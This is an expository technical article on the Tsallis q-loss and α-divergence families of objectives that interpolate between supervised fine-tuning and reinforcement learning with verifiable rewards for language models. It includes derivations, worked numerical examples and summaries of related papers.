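# Alpha-divergence and Tsallis objectives between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for language models

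## What do supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each optimise?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) are two standard ways to train a pretrained language model further, for instance to solve mathematics problems. In SFT, people or other models supply target texts, and training raises the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to those texts. In RLVR, the model writes its own attempts, an automatic check marks each one right or wrong, and training raises the probability of a right answer. In the simplest case, RLVR maximises a probability P and SFT maximises log P. Researchers have built families of objectives in which changing a single parameter moves the objective from one to the other. Some replace the ordinary logarithm with a generalised version, the Tsallis q-logarithm. Others use α-divergences, which generalise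 a common measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

### From token probabilities to the success probability

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

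$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the text that follows it and $\theta$ the model's parameters. Such products shrink fast. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, takes a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a nine-word sentence: a model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would give the sentence a probability of about $2.84 \times 10^{-41}$. Logarithms turn the product into a sum of nine terms of −10.37 each, which a computer handles easily. (All logarithms here are natural.)

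Models trained for reasoning first write a rationale, the working that leads up to an answer. Many different rationales can end in the same answer, and the check usually looks only at the answer. The relevant quantity is therefore the success probability, which Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, define as a sum over every rationale $z$ that the model might write before the correct answer $y^*$:

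$$P_\theta(x) = \sum_{z} \pi_\theta(z, y^* \mid x)$$

Suppose a model has only three possible rationales for a multiplication problem, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and gives the correct answer after them with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0 respectively. The probability of a correct answer is then P = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48. If several answers count as correct, such as 408 and 408.0, the sum includes all of them. A real model has too many possible rationales to sum over, so practitioners sample complete outputs from the model, called rollouts, and estimate P as the fraction that pass the check.

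Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. For a prompt where each output is correct with probability P, it equals $1 - (1-P)^k$, so a prompt with P = 0.001 has a pass@256 of about 23%. Two models with the same average pass@1 across prompts can differ in average pass@k. A model that always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest scores 50% at every k. A model with P = 0.5 on every prompt also scores 50% at k = 1, but scores above 99.9% by k = 16.

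### The two objectives and their gradients

The SFT loss for one target text is minus its log-probability, and training follows the gradient of that loss downhill:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}} = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Supervised fine-tuning is an instance of what robotics researchers were already calling behaviour cloning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes each token as a decision and training as raising the log-probability of the decisions a demonstrator made.

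If the target text is a bare answer and the model writes no rationale, the SFT loss is exactly −log P. If the target includes a rationale, the loss covers only one term of the sum that makes up P. Since one term cannot exceed the sum, SFT then raises a lower bound on log P.

RLVR starts from a reward $R(o)$ that equals 1 if the output $o$, rationale and answer together, passes the check and 0 otherwise. The average of a quantity that is only ever 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so the expected reward for a prompt is simply P. Its gradient takes three lines:

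$$\nabla_\theta P = \sum_o R(o)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(o \mid x)$$

$$= \sum_o R(o)\, \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)$$

$$= \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x) \big]$$

The step from the first line to the second uses the identity $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. The last line is an average over the model's own outputs, so we can estimate it by sampling even though the check is not differentiable. Ronald Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. With a right-or-wrong reward, it means sampling some outputs, dropping the wrong ones and taking an SFT step on the right ones. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, make this observation about most reinforcement learning for language models. The updates look like supervised learning,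 except that the model being trained wrote the target texts.

Now compare P with log P for a single prompt. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta \log P = \frac{1}{P}\, \nabla_\theta P$$

The two gradients have the same direction but different lengths. A model might answer one prompt correctly half the time and another once in a thousand attempts.

| | P = 0.5 | P = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss 1 − P | 0.5 | 0.999 |
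| Loss −log P | 0.69 | 6.91 |
| Factor on the gradient of P, expected reward | 1 | 1 |
| Factor on the gradient of P, log P | 2 | 1,000 |
| Gain in P if P rises by 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Gain in log P if P rises by 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.69 |

Raising the success rate by 0.001 increases P equally on both prompts, but it increases log P nearly 350 times as much on the hard prompt, where it doubles the success rate. If training used only one prompt, a larger learning rate would have the same effect as the factor 1/P in the gradient of log P. When a batch contains both prompts, the update is a sum over them, so the factor changes the relative size of the terms and therefore the direction of the update.

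Davis and Recht also rewrite the gradient of log P as the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)$ over the model's correct outputs alone. Maximising log P therefore means taking a full-strength SFT step on the model's own successes, however rare they are, while maximising expected reward means taking the same step multiplied by P. On the hard prompt the multiplier is 0.001, so training on expected reward is very slow there. The factor 1/P does not remove the need to find a success. With 16 rollouts at P = 0.001, the chance of seeing at least one correct output is 1.6%, and Davis and Recht point out that no reweighting helps a model that never produces a correct answer.

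Expected reward and log P both reach their maximum at P = 1, and for a single prompt, maximising any increasing function of P is the same problem. Davis and Recht conclude that there is no general reason to prefer one such function to another, and liken the choice to that between loss functions in ordinary classification. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that log P is the principled objective, and that people use expected reward only because they cannot differentiate through the sampling. A model with enough capacity and training time to reach P = 1 on every prompt gets a perfect score under either objective, but if training stops short of that, the choice of objective affects which prompts training has concentrated on.

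### Forward and reverse KL

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, and it is not symmetric. Write $p$ for a target distribution over outputs and $\pi$ for the model:

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

Forward KL is large when the model gives little probability to something the target makes likely, while reverse KL is large when the model produces things the target makes unlikely. The difference matters most when the model cannot match the target.

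Suppose the target gives probability 0.55 to a good answer A, 0.44 to a second good answer B and 0.01 to a bad answer C, and the model is too limited to cover both good answers without also giving C substantial probability. It can either concentrate on A, with probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for A, B and C, or cover both good answers, with (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

| | Settles on A | Covers A and B, spills onto C |
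|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.35 | 0.31 |
| Reverse KL | 0.53 | 0.78 |

Minimising forward KL selects the broad model despite its bad answers, while minimising reverse KL selects the narrow model even though it misses B. Researchers call these behaviours mass-covering and mode-seeking. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) illustrates them by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two well-separated peaks. Under forward KL the curve stretches across both peaks and the gap between them, but under reverse KL it sits on one peak. According to a proposition in *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, if a target consists of separate components and the model reproduces one of them perfectly, reverse KL equals minus the log of that component's weight. A model that misses half the target in this way therefore has a reverse KL of log 2, about 0.69, but an infinite forward KL.

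SFT minimises forward KL. If the target texts come from a distribution $p$, the average SFT loss equals the forward KL from $p$ to the model plus a constant that does not depend on the model. RLVR's link to reverse KL depends on adding a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the base model. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, reproduce the argument that maximising reward minus this penalty is the same as minimising reverse KL to a particular target, which is the base model's distribution with each correct answer's probability multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$ and the result rescaled to sum to 1. They attribute the loss of variety that often follows RLVR to this minimisation of reverse KL. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* warns against applying the textbook intuition unchanged, because the penalty also shapes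 the target, which can be narrow whichever divergence is used.

Without the penalty, the objective is just P, with no target distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) illustrates this with a base model that has five possible outputs, three of which are correct and have probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. A trained model could keep those proportions and give the correct outputs with probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, or it could give the first one every time. Expected reward is 1 and log P is 0 in both cases, so neither distinguishes the two models. Only a divergence to a target that contains all three answers does, so moving from P to log P is not obviously the same change as moving from reverse to forward KL.

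### GRPO and the usual order of training

The RLVR algorithm that most of this literature uses as its baseline is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt GRPO samples a group of outputs, scores them and converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

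The update then raises the log-probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. If 4 of 16 outputs are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes no reward signal. PPO, an earlier algorithm, trains a second network to predict rewards, and this network is often as large as the model. GRPO uses the group mean instead. It keeps PPO's clipping, which limits how far one batch can move the model, and its standard form includes a KL penalty towards a reference model.

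Developers usually run SFT first and RLVR second. The best-known example is the model in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which was trained on thousands of worked examples, then with GRPO using 16 outputs per question, and then with another round of each method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the first SFT stage is meant to teach the format and avoid unstable training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, however, skipped SFT, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although its rationales were hard to read and mixed languages. It already solved 15.6% of the problems before RLVR, so it had successes to reinforce. Lin and Ie, by contrast, focus on the cold start, where P is close to zero and RLVR alone stalls. They interpret the usual order as a single abrupt switch from a log P type of objective to P.

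GRPO, a widely used algorithm, does not exactly maximise P, because dividing by the standard deviation changes the weight of each prompt. Davis and Recht calculate that, with a very large group, the factor on the gradient of P becomes $1/\sqrt{P(1-P)}$. This factor is 2 for the prompt with P = 0.5 and about 32 for the prompt with P = 0.001. For the latter prompt, the factor is 1 under expected reward and 1,000 under log P. On hard prompts, at least, GRPO's weighting therefore falls between those of expected reward and log P, although its designers did not choose it for that reason.

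## How does one parameter join expected reward to log-likelihood?

Training on expected reward multiplies the gradient of P by 1, and training on log P multiplies it by 1/P. GRPO's factor, $1/\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, is close to $1/\sqrt{P}$ on prompts that the model rarely solves. These are the powers $P^0$, $P^{-1}$ and $P^{-1/2}$, which suggests a whole family of objectives with the factor $P^{-q}$, for any q from 0 to 1. (GRPO itself is not a member, because its factor rises again once P passes 0.5.) Integrating the factor gives the loss that produces it:

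$$\int_P^1 u^{-q}\, du = \frac{1 - P^{1-q}}{1-q}$$

Lin and Ie train reasoning models on this loss. They call q "commitment", meaning how fast the model commits to the answers in its training data, and they write the loss with the Tsallis q-logarithm:

$$\ln_q(u) = \frac{u^{1-q} - 1}{1-q}, \qquad \ell_q = -\ln_q P = \frac{1 - P^{1-q}}{1-q}$$

### The two ends

At q = 0 the q-loss is 1 − P. At q = 1 the formula reads 0/0, so we need a limit. Writing $P^{1-q}$ as $e^{(1-q)\log P}$ and expanding the exponential gives

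$$\ell_q = \frac{1 - \big(1 + (1-q)\log P + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)^2 (\log P)^2 + \dots\big)}{1-q} = -\log P - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)(\log P)^2 - \dots$$

As q approaches 1, every term after the first vanishes, which leaves −log P. For P = 0.01, the loss is 4.50 at q = 0.99 and 4.61 at q = 1. When q is below 1, the loss is at most 1/(1 − q). A prompt that the model never solves has a loss of 1 at q = 0, 2 at q = 0.5, 4 at q = 0.75 and infinity at q = 1.

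Since the expected reward on a prompt is P, the q = 0 loss is one minus the expected reward. Written out over rationales $z$ and answers $y$, for a reward of 1 when the answer matches the reference $y^*$ exactly and 0 otherwise, the proof is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_z \sum_y \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\, \mathbb{1}[y = y^*] = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z, y^* \mid x) = P$$

The indicator removes every answer except $y^*$, and the remaining term is by definition the success probability P. Over the training set, the mean of 1 − P equals one minus the mean reward, so minimising it maximises the mean reward.

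The proof depends on P and the reward being defined for the same event. In Lin and Ie's experiments, the strict reward requires the closing tags and the answer to match a reference string character for character. Lin and Ie also train GRPO with a looser reward based only on the last answer block. The same model can have a much higher P under the looser check, because P then sums over more outputs.

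### Two ways to write the gradient

The derivative of $\ln_q(u)$ is $u^{-q}$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_q = -P^{-q}\, \nabla_\theta P = P^{-q}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_0$$

Since $\nabla P = P\, \nabla \log P$, the gradient of the q = 0 loss is P times the gradient of the q = 1 loss. Substituting this gives a second form:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_q = P^{-q}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_0 = P^{1-q}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_1$$

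The gradient can be written as the reinforcement-learning gradient multiplied by $P^{-q}$ or as the log-likelihood gradient multiplied by $P^{1-q}$, which Lin and Ie call a dual factorisation. With P = 0.01 and q = 0.75, the first factor is 31.6 and the second is 0.316. The two forms agree because the log-likelihood gradient is 100 times as long as the reinforcement-learning gradient at this value of P. The table gives $P^{-q}$, the weight relative to the reinforcement-learning gradient.

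| | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.75 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.68 | 2 |
| P = 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 31.6 | 100 |
| P = 0.000001 | 1 | 1,000 | 31,623 | 1,000,000 |

The choice of q hardly matters for a prompt that the model solves half the time. Lin and Ie worked with smaller probabilities than the one in the bottom row. They gave Qwen 3 0.6B, a small open-weight model, problems without any instructions on the task or the answer format. On each of three benchmarks, its estimated P was at most $10^{-8}$ for all 64 prompts in the first training batch. At $P = 10^{-9}$, the weight is about 5.6 million for q = 0.75 and a billion for q = 1.

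### Why a learning rate or Adam cannot do the same

As with switching between P and log P, changing q only rescales the gradient for a single prompt, but it can change the direction of an update over a batch.

Take one parameter that two prompts share. The model solves the easy prompt with P = 0.5 and the hard one with P = 0.01. Raising the parameter by a small amount raises log P on the easy prompt at a rate of 1, and lowers it on the hard prompt at a rate of 2. The combined push on the parameter is then

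$$0.5^{\,1-q} \times 1 - 0.01^{\,1-q} \times 2$$

This gradient is 0.48 at q = 0, 0.21 at q = 0.75 and −1 at q = 1. Training therefore moves the parameter up at the reinforcement-learning end and down at the likelihood end, and the sign changes near q = 0.82. Changing the learning rate can't reproduce this reversal, because a positive learning rate never changes the gradient's sign. A larger learning rate also scales up the step for every prompt in the batch. Giving a prompt with P = 0.000001 the step it would get from log P takes a learning rate a million times higher, and a prompt with P = 0.5 then gets a step 500,000 times longer than log P would give it.

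Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks, sets the step for each parameter by dividing a running average of its gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Lin and Ie point out that this divisor is the same for all the examples, so it doesn't change their relative weights. In the two-prompt case, Adam divides the total gradient by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign. If each prompt had its own parameters, Adam would cancel much of the difference in weight, but the prompts given to a language model share nearly all of its parameters.

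An image classification experiment in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) fits this account. It trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using Adam with its default settings. With −log P as the loss, test accuracy reached 39.92% after 7 passes through the data. With mean absolute error, which here equals 2 − 2P, or twice the q = 0 loss, the best accuracy in 2,000 passes was 38.29%. The training labels were clean, so the slow learning came from the loss.

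### A sum against a product

In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) compared the two ends of the family before anyone had connected them through q. They trained a model to turn English instructions, such as to put a man in a yellow hat to the left of a woman in blue, into short programs. The training data gave the correct final arrangement of people or objects but no program. The reward is 1 if a program produces that arrangement and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward on an example equals the likelihood of the correct arrangement, summed over all programs. Over a training set, reinforcement learning maximises the sum of these likelihoods, while maximum likelihood maximises their product.

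Minimising the mean q-loss is the same as maximising the power mean of the success probabilities with exponent 1 − q. This is the arithmetic mean at q = 0, the geometric mean at q = 1, and an average between the two for intermediate q. A model with a success probability of 0.5 on each of two prompts has a power mean of 0.5 at every q. A model with 0.98 on one prompt and 0.02 on the other has a power mean of 0.5 at q = 0, 0.32 at q = 0.5 and 0.14 at q = 1. Lin and Ie prove more generally that, for any q above 0, uneven success probabilities give a higher mean q-loss than even ones with the same arithmetic mean.

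Guu and colleagues tested the two weightings with the same search method and optimiser (Adam). On test examples with five instructions, the expected-reward weighting gave accuracies between 0.0% and 0.6% in their three domains, and the likelihood weighting gave 48.3%, 34.3% and 33.5%. That gap overstates the case against reinforcement learning, because REINFORCE in its usual form, with sampled programs and some random exploration, reached 44.6%, 37.3% and 33.9%. They note that the exploration skews the gradient towards more even weights, so this run did not follow the pure expected-reward gradient.

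### Earlier versions of the loss

The q-logarithm takes its usual name from the physicist Constantino Tsallis. As da Costa and Modenesi (2026) recount in *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence*, Tsallis proposed a generalised entropy in 1988 for physical systems that standard statistical mechanics describes badly, such as those with long-range forces or long memory:

$$S_q = \frac{1 - \sum_i p_i^q}{q - 1} = \sum_i p_i \ln_q \frac{1}{p_i}$$

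At q = 1 this is Shannon's entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. For two independent systems, Shannon entropies add, while Tsallis entropies have an extra term, $(1-q)\,S_q(A)\,S_q(B)$. The q-logarithm has the same property:

$$\ln_q(uv) = \ln_q u + \ln_q v + (1-q)\ln_q u \,\ln_q v$$

For language models, this means the loss on an answer is no longer the sum of its token losses. If an answer has two tokens with probability 0.1 each, the q = 0 loss on the whole answer is 0.99, but the two token losses add up to 1.8. Applying the q-loss to each token is therefore a different method from applying it to P.

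Statisticians had the formula before Tsallis. *Maximum L$q$-likelihood estimation* (Ferrari and Yang, 2010) traces Tsallis entropy to Havrda and Charvát in 1967 and identifies the q-logarithm as the Box–Cox transformation, a standard tool for reshaping data. The paper replaces the logarithm in maximum-likelihood estimation with the q-logarithm, using the same convention for q as Lin and Ie. Each observation's weight is then its probability density under the model raised to the power 1 − q, which is the same shrinking factor $P^{1-q}$ as before.

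Ferrari and Yang's main aim with this method was precision in small samples, although Lin and Ie describe it as aimed at robustness. The method introduces some bias but makes estimates vary less from sample to sample. With q fixed, the estimated rate of an exponential distribution converges to the true rate divided by q, so q = 0.5 would double it. Ferrari and Yang therefore let q approach 1 as the sample grows. In this example, the improvement comes from values slightly above 1, outside the range that joins the two training methods. Later work examined robustness. *Robust Hypothesis Testing via Lq-Likelihood* (2013) attributes it to the q-logarithm's lower bound for q between 0 and 1, which limits how much one very unlikely observation can lower the total. *Robust Maximum $L_q$-Likelihood Covariance Estimation for Replicated Spatial Data* (2024) extends a 2012 analysis by Ferrari and La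 Vecchia to spatial measurements and shows that the influence of a single observation stays bounded for q below 1.

Zhang and Sabuncu applied the loss to neural networks, under the name generalised cross-entropy, to deal with mislabelled training images. A network usually assigns a low probability to a wrong label, so −log P gives that image a large weight. Their parameter is 1 − q, with the logarithm at 0 and mean absolute error at 1, so their recommended value of 0.7 is q = 0.3 here. With 40% of the CIFAR-100 training labels changed at random, test accuracy was 48.2% for −log P, 9.0% for mean absolute error and 61.8% for the intermediate loss. But the intermediate loss did worse than −log P, at 76.7% against 80.1%, when they instead relabelled 40% of the images in certain CIFAR-10 classes as a similar class, for example cats as dogs. They suggest that the network had become confident in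 the wrong labels.

The α-loss came from research on privacy, where it measures how well an adversary can infer a private attribute. Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification*, adapted it to classification:

$$\ell^{\alpha} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}\left(1 - P^{\,1 - 1/\alpha}\right)$$

Setting q = 1/α turns this into the q-loss. At α = 1 the loss is −log P, and at α = ∞ it is 1 − P. At α = 1/2, or q = 2, it is 1/P − 1, which puts more weight on unlikely labels than the logarithm does. They recommend α above 1 for data with wrong labels and below 1 for data with rare classes. A high α makes optimisation harder. For a logistic model, the expected loss is convex up to α = 1, so every local minimum is a global one, but it can be non-convex for larger α. This α is a different parameter from the one in an α-divergence.

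| | Printed parameter | −log P at | 1 − P at | Conversion | Favoured values, as q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrari and Yang | q | 1 | 0 (limit) | none | close to 1 |
| Zhang and Sabuncu | q | 0 | 1 | 1 − printed value | 0.3 |
| Sypherd and colleagues | α | 1 | ∞ | 1/α | 0.125 to 1.25 |

### When P is a sum over unseen rationales

In image classification, P is a single output of the network, so its exact value is available. For a reasoning model, P is a sum over every rationale that could precede the answer, so training has to estimate P and its gradient from sampled rationales. $P^{-q}$ is hardest to estimate accurately when P is small.

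Zhang and Sabuncu treat a low P as a sign that the label may be wrong, and one version of their method ignores any image whose label has a probability below 0.5. That rule would discard nearly the whole training set for a reasoning model at a cold start, because the model gives almost every correct answer a tiny probability. Lin and Ie accordingly get most of their best cold-start results at q = 0.75 or 0.85, far closer to the likelihood end than Zhang and Sabuncu's 0.3. A hard problem and a wrong answer key both produce a small P, so the loss cannot distinguish them.

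A further problem is that q does not change the relative weights of hidden rationales. The gradient of log P averages over the model's correct outputs, so each rationale has a weight proportional to its contribution to P. In the multiplication example with P = 0.48, the first rationale contributes 0.45 and the second 0.03, so they have 94% and 6% of the weight. The factor $P^{1-q}$ multiplies both by the same number, so this split is the same at every q, even if the first rationale reaches the answer by luck and the second is sound.

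Guu and colleagues met this problem on a large scale. They found that an average of at least 1,600 programs per example produced the correct arrangement, and almost none of them expressed what the instruction meant. On one training example, their maximum-likelihood model put 89% of its probability on a program that picked out a person by position, although the instruction described the person's clothes. A higher learning rate would not help here either, because it would also lengthen the steps towards the wrong program. They instead added a second parameter, β. Within each example, they raise the programs' shares to the power β and rescale them to sum to 1, so β = 1 keeps the original shares and β = 0 makes them equal. On five-instruction tests, reducing β from 1 to 0 raised accuracy from 33.5% to 42.4% in the domain with the most complex programs, but lowered it from 34.3% to 23.5% in another.

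## Do α-divergences trace the same line between the two methods?

The q-loss depends on the model only through P, so it is unaffected by how the model's successes are spread over different solutions. A divergence to a target distribution also depends on this spread. The family of α-divergences runs from reverse KL to forward KL and, with a suitable target, from reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning. It shares its reinforcement-learning end with the q-loss family. If only one output is correct, the two families coincide throughout, but if several are correct, their likelihood ends differ.

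### The α-divergence and its limits

Let $t(y)$ be the probability that the target gives to an output $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the probability that the model gives to it. For α between 0 and 1, the α-divergence is

$$D_\alpha(t \,\|\, \pi) = \frac{1 - \sum_y t(y)^{\alpha}\, \pi(y)^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

Each term in the sum is a weighted geometric mean of the two probabilities. If the distributions are identical, the terms add up to 1 and the divergence is 0. If they have no outputs in common, every term is 0 and the divergence takes its largest value, which is 4 at α = 0.5.

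At α = 1 the formula reads 0/0, as the q-loss did at q = 1. Writing $t^\alpha \pi^{1-\alpha}$ as $t\, e^{(1-\alpha)\log(\pi/t)}$ and expanding the exponential gives

$$\sum_y t^{\alpha} \pi^{1-\alpha} = \sum_y t\left(1 + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{\pi}{t} + \dots\right) = 1 - (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, \pi) + \dots$$

The factors of 1 − α cancel, which leaves the forward KL. Near α = 0, the same steps give the reverse KL if we factor out $\pi$ instead of $t$. This limit is finite only if the target gives some probability to everything the model might produce.

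For the narrow and the broad model compared earlier, intermediate values of α give divergences between the two KL values.

| | α = 0 (reverse KL) | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (forward KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles on A | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| Covers A and B, spills onto C | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

The narrow model has the lower divergence up to about α = 0.21, and the broad model has the lower divergence after that.

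### Two directions towards one target

The link between these divergences and the two training methods predates large language models. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, worked on speech recognition and translation. They objected that maximum likelihood treats all wrong outputs as equally wrong, whether a translation has one bad word or nothing to do with the original. Their reward $r(y)$ is graded, for example minus the number of edits that separate an output from the reference text. They turn it into a target distribution:

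$$t(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)/\tau}}{Z_\tau}, \qquad Z_\tau = \sum_{y'} e^{r(y')/\tau}$$

The temperature τ controls how far the target spreads away from the reference. As τ approaches 0, only the reference remains.

Reinforcement learning often adds a bonus for entropy, $H(\pi)$, which keeps the model's outputs varied. Substituting the target into the definition of reverse KL shows that this regularised objective is a divergence in disguise:

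$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \tau H(\pi) = -\tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, t) + \tau \log Z_\tau$$

The last term does not depend on the model, so maximising the left side minimises the reverse KL to $t$. Reward-augmented maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL to the same $t$ by sampling outputs from the target and taking ordinary SFT steps on them. Both objectives are optimal when the model equals the target.

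The practical difference is that the reward-augmented method samples from a fixed distribution, while reinforcement learning samples from the model, which changes during training and at first produces almost nothing worth rewarding. Norouzi and colleagues could therefore start from random parameters, whereas all earlier attempts at reinforcement learning on such tasks had started from a model already trained by maximum likelihood.

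The target distribution can put most of its probability on sentences other than the reference. By their counting formula, a nine-word sentence has about 608,000 neighbours one edit away when the vocabulary has 32,000 words. At τ = 0.1, each neighbour is $e^{-10}$ times as likely as the reference, but together they are about 28 times as likely. In their best runs, the model rarely trained on the original reference, yet it did better than a model trained only on references.

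Koyamada, Kikuchi and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Sequence Model Training via α-divergence Minimization*, filled in the space between the two directions. They kept the reward-based target and minimised the α-divergence to it. Differentiating the definition gives

$$\nabla_\theta D_\alpha(t \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = -\frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_y t(y)^{\alpha}\, \pi_\theta(y)^{1-\alpha}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

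With an α-divergence, each output gets an SFT step weighted by a mix of the target's probability and the model's. At α = 1, the weight is the target's probability alone. The q-loss instead always divides the weight among correct outputs in proportion to the model's probabilities.

The experiments used German-to-English translation with about 150,000 sentence pairs and measured overlap with reference translations by BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the model picked the likeliest word at each step, α = 0.5 scored 28.02, maximum likelihood 27.96 and the reward-augmented method 27.50. The other two values tested, α = 0.3 and α = 0.7, scored below maximum likelihood. With a wider search for likely translations, α = 0.5 scored 28.49, maximum likelihood 28.26 and the reward-augmented method 28.35. Gaps this small are weak evidence that the middle of the family is better.

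Koyamada and colleagues trained on reference translations with up to a fifth of their words replaced at random, reweighting these samples to fit the gradient formula. The model never trained on its own outputs, even near the reinforcement-learning end, so in this respect the method was further from RLVR than its objective suggests. They proposed moving from the likelihood end towards the reinforcement-learning end during training, but left this for future work.

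### Using the base model's correct outputs as the target

A right-or-wrong check gives no graded reward. If the formula above used only that check, then at a low temperature the target would give every passing output the same probability, however strange the text. Kruszewski and colleagues instead take the base model's distribution and remove the wrong outputs:

$$t(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, v(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, v(y)$$

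Here $v(y)$ is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 otherwise, so Z is the base model's success probability. In the earlier example with three correct outputs, the target gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

Among all distributions that are always correct, this one is closest to the base model. For any such distribution $d$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(d \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathrm{KL}(d \,\|\, t) + \log\frac{1}{Z}$$

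and the right side is smallest when $d = t$.

The target of RLVR with a KL penalty, mentioned earlier, is a softened version of this one, in which wrong outputs keep some probability:

$$t_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{v(y)/\beta}}{Z_\beta}$$

The proof, which they take from earlier work by Korbak and colleagues, writes out the reverse KL and collects the terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, t_\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} - \frac{v(y)}{\beta}\right] + \log Z_\beta$$

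$$= -\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(P - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})\Big) + \log Z_\beta$$

The large bracket is the penalised RLVR objective, so raising it lowers the reverse KL. Kruszewski and colleagues add that $t_\beta$ approaches $t$ as β approaches 0. The rate of convergence depends on the prompt, since the softened target gives correct outputs a total probability of $Z / (Z + (1-Z)e^{-1/\beta})$.

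| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model succeeds half the time | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| Base model succeeds once in 1,000 | 0.0027 | 0.957 |

With β = 1, the softened target for the hard prompt is still wrong more than 99% of the time.

The correspondence fails at β = 0, where the target excludes wrong answers. Language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, including wrong answers, so the reverse KL to that target is infinite. RLVR still works without the penalty, as plain REINFORCE.

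### From the divergence to a training algorithm

To minimise the α-divergence with rollouts, the gradient has to be an average over the model's own outputs. Taking a factor of $\pi_\theta(y)$ out of each weight does this:

$$\nabla_\theta D_\alpha(t \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(\frac{t(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right)^{\alpha} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

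This is REINFORCE with $(t/\pi)^\alpha$ in place of the reward. The algorithm of Kruszewski and colleagues, α-DPG (DPG stands for distributional policy gradient), drops the constant 1/α, subtracts 1 and sets a ceiling of 10. In the orientation used here, where α = 1 is forward KL, their pseudo-reward is

$$\hat R(y) = \min\left(\left(\frac{t(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right)^{\alpha} - 1,\; 10\right)$$

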